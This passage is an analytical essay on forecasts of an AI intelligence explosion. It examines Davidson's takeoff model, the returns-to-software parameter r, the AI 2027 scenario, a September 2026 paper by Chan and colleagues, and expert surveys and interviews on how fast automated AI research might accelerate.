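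Davidson ranks returns to software research only fourth among the inputs that matter most for takeoff speed. A simpler calculation of his, which leaves out AI automation, helps to explain why. Effective compute grows by about 0.4 powers of ten a year in this calculation, and software supplies only a third of that growth. Of the four powers of ten to be covered, the first comes from giving the largest training run a bigger share of the world's chips, and the other three take about seven and a half years. We calculate that doubling the software return to 2.5 would shorten this to 5.6 years, and halving it would lengthen it to 9. A fourfold change in the software return therefore changes the speed by a factor of only 1.6, because most of the growth comes from chips and spending.

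The return matters far more once AI does all the research. Davidson expected the first doubling of software after that point to take a month or less, and thought superintelligence would probably follow within a year. In Jones's equation, with a first doubling of one month, λ at 1 and a fixed stock of computers, a thousandfold improvement takes about three months when r is 2.5, six months when r is 1.25 and two years when r is 0.8. This calculation ignores shortages of computing power for experiments, which can slow software research in Davidson's full model.

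### AI 2027

The best-known forecast of a fast takeoff is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, summarised it for the researchers they interviewed. In their summary, AI systems do research tasks under human direction at the start of 2027. Later that year they run open-ended research projects by themselves, using thousands of chips, and by the end of the year they improve themselves faster than people can follow.

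AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gives dates only for an early step, a "superhuman coder" that can handle the real programming work of a leading AI company. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic each extended the trend in time horizons and arrived at a median of 2027. Lifland's 80 per cent interval ran from 2025 to 2039. A month later, a change in the model's method moved his median to 2029 and his interval to 2026–2052.

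Whether the rest of the AI 2027 scenario could fit into a year depends on both r and how fast automated research is at the start. If the rest requires another thousandfold gain in software efficiency, and λ is again 1, an r of 0.95 is enough when the first doubling takes one month, even though progress is then slowing down. When the first doubling takes three months, r has to be about 1.6. Events like those in AI 2027 could therefore happen that quickly without self-sustaining acceleration, and an r above 1 would not guarantee them.

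### The September 2026 paper

Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Their unusual prominence could easily lead news reports to present the paper's conclusions as more certain than they are.

The paper makes its most confident claims about automation. It describes AI as "on track" to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and argues that people should take seriously the possibility of full automation in that time. It claims only that preliminary evidence suggests an intelligence explosion is possible. It puts current productivity gains below the threshold for an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close, and gives no probability of one. Its case for urgent preparation depends on the stakes as well as the odds.

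Chan and colleagues conclude that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion, but they admit this finding "relies on limited data and stylized modeling assumptions". They take central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from Ho and Whitfill's work on three areas of AI research, but the 90 per cent range extends below 1 in two of those areas. They also concede that, on the limited data available, an explosion through software alone is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow.

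To calculate speed, they start with software efficiency doubling in 4.5 months and average Ho and Whitfill's figures to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling then takes 76 per cent as long as the last. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast, which would mean a year's progress at today's pace every five weeks.

Since Ho and Whitfill themselves consider a λ above 1 unrealistic, the table repeats the calculation with λ set to 1.

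| r | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1.2 years |
| 1.4 | 1.9 years |
| 1.2 | 3.1 years |
| 1.1 | 5.5 years |
| 1 or less | never |

The tenfold speed-up arrives nearly two years later at the bottom of the range of r that Chan and colleagues use than at the top, and a slightly lower value delays it by years more. They list reasons r might be higher or lower than estimated. For example, Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in a field, and a count that is too narrow or too broad can bias the estimate of r in either direction.

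Clark has made more specific forecasts of his own. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he put the chance of an AI system building its successor with no human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028. These forecasts are for full automation, which would not necessarily speed up progress. A system could build a successor without help but take longer than today's human teams do, or produce one that is only slightly better. Clark works for a company that is trying to build such a system, so he knows more than outsiders but has an interest in the answer.

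### What surveys have asked

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey about a temporary speed-up. They questioned eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting other events. The main question was whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would mean progress three times as fast. The median estimate of the probability was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters.

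The question doesn't require the faster pace to last or to come from software alone, so the 20 per cent is not an estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion. The two-year period would also have to start by the beginning of 2027. METR later estimated that Anthropic has doubled its pace, but that estimate covers a single company and uses a different baseline. Even if the whole industry had matched it, progress would soon have to speed up by a further 50 per cent to meet the question's threshold.

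Participants also said how certain evidence would change their forecasts. If AI outperformed people at open-ended, month-long research projects, the superforecasters' median would rise from 8 to 18 per cent, and the experts' from 20 to 20.5. High scores on day-long research tasks would have been little evidence to either group, since many participants already expected them by 2027. The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. The experts' median was above 18 per cent for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent for all four. With eight experts, the median is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth answers, so one changed answer can move it noticeably.

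In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited, asking for reasons instead of probabilities. The 25 included seven people who worked at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Yet in 16 of the interviews, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven participants mentioned computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI.

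Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often expected major obstacles. To explain the difference, interviewees said that company staff have watched progress up close and seen earlier objections fail, but also that believers are more likely to join such companies, which need to impress investors. They said academics remember decades of broken promises, and one participant added that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion at a university risks looking like a crackpot. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, found similar disagreement about how likely extreme scenarios are.

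The interviews can't show what AI researchers in general think. Only 14 per cent of those invited took part, and the team found many of them through papers on self-improvement or personal contacts. The definition they heard is also a problem, because it described an intelligence explosion as a self-sustaining process that results in "exponential growth in AI capabilities", and growth at a constant exponential rate is not accelerating. Someone who accepted the idea as defined might still expect an r of exactly 1.

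### How earlier forecasts have fared

Several of Davidson's inputs now look too cautious. He assumed that software efficiency for advanced AI would double every 2.5 years, while Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months. He also expected world spending on AI computing to double about every three years once investors saw its potential, but the largest companies' capital spending is doubling about every 15 months. The *Monte Carlo analysis* of his model gave 2036 or 2037 as the median date for AI that could automate 20 per cent of research tasks in software and hardware, and a 10 per cent chance that it would arrive before late 2026. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research in August 2026. That is a looser standard, because people supervised the work, but few readers of the median forecast would have expected even that so soon.

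A larger panel of experts may also have been too cautious, at least about mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 6 per cent a year. OpenAI announced a solution within about a year. Even if the proof stands, one early success doesn't refute a probabilistic forecast.

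Forecasters have also overestimated AI by assuming that success on tests would carry over to real work. The developers in METR's 2025 trial expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down. AI 2027's earliest dates for a superhuman coder fell in 2025, but in 2026 people still had to rescue many of OpenAI's longer automated tasks. These results don't show how well anyone can predict a self-sustaining acceleration, because no forecast of one has come due yet.

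### What expert opinion adds

Experts may agree because they have read the same papers, and collecting more opinions based on the same estimates of r doesn't make those estimates more accurate. Tom Davidson wrote the 2023 model, helped write Forethought's analysis of returns to research, and co-authored both the network model and the September 2026 paper. Many forecasters rely on METR's time horizons, which several interviewees brought up unprompted. If the errors of 25 forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their answers gives about as much information as asking two independent forecasters.

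The spread of experts' best guesses also understates their uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounts for only about half of the variation in their forecasts. The other half is each expert's own uncertainty, which doesn't appear in a chart of medians.

Expert opinion is more useful where experts know something that outsiders don't. Staff at an AI company can see which experiments are waiting for computers and how often an agent's idea turns out to be worth pursuing, and companies publish little of this information. Conditional forecasts also help, because they show what would change people's minds. In METR's pilot, the experts gave a threefold speed-up a probability above 50 per cent if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Such a panel could establish that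 AI had automated research, but measuring r would still require data on how much progress the automated researchers make as their numbers grow.
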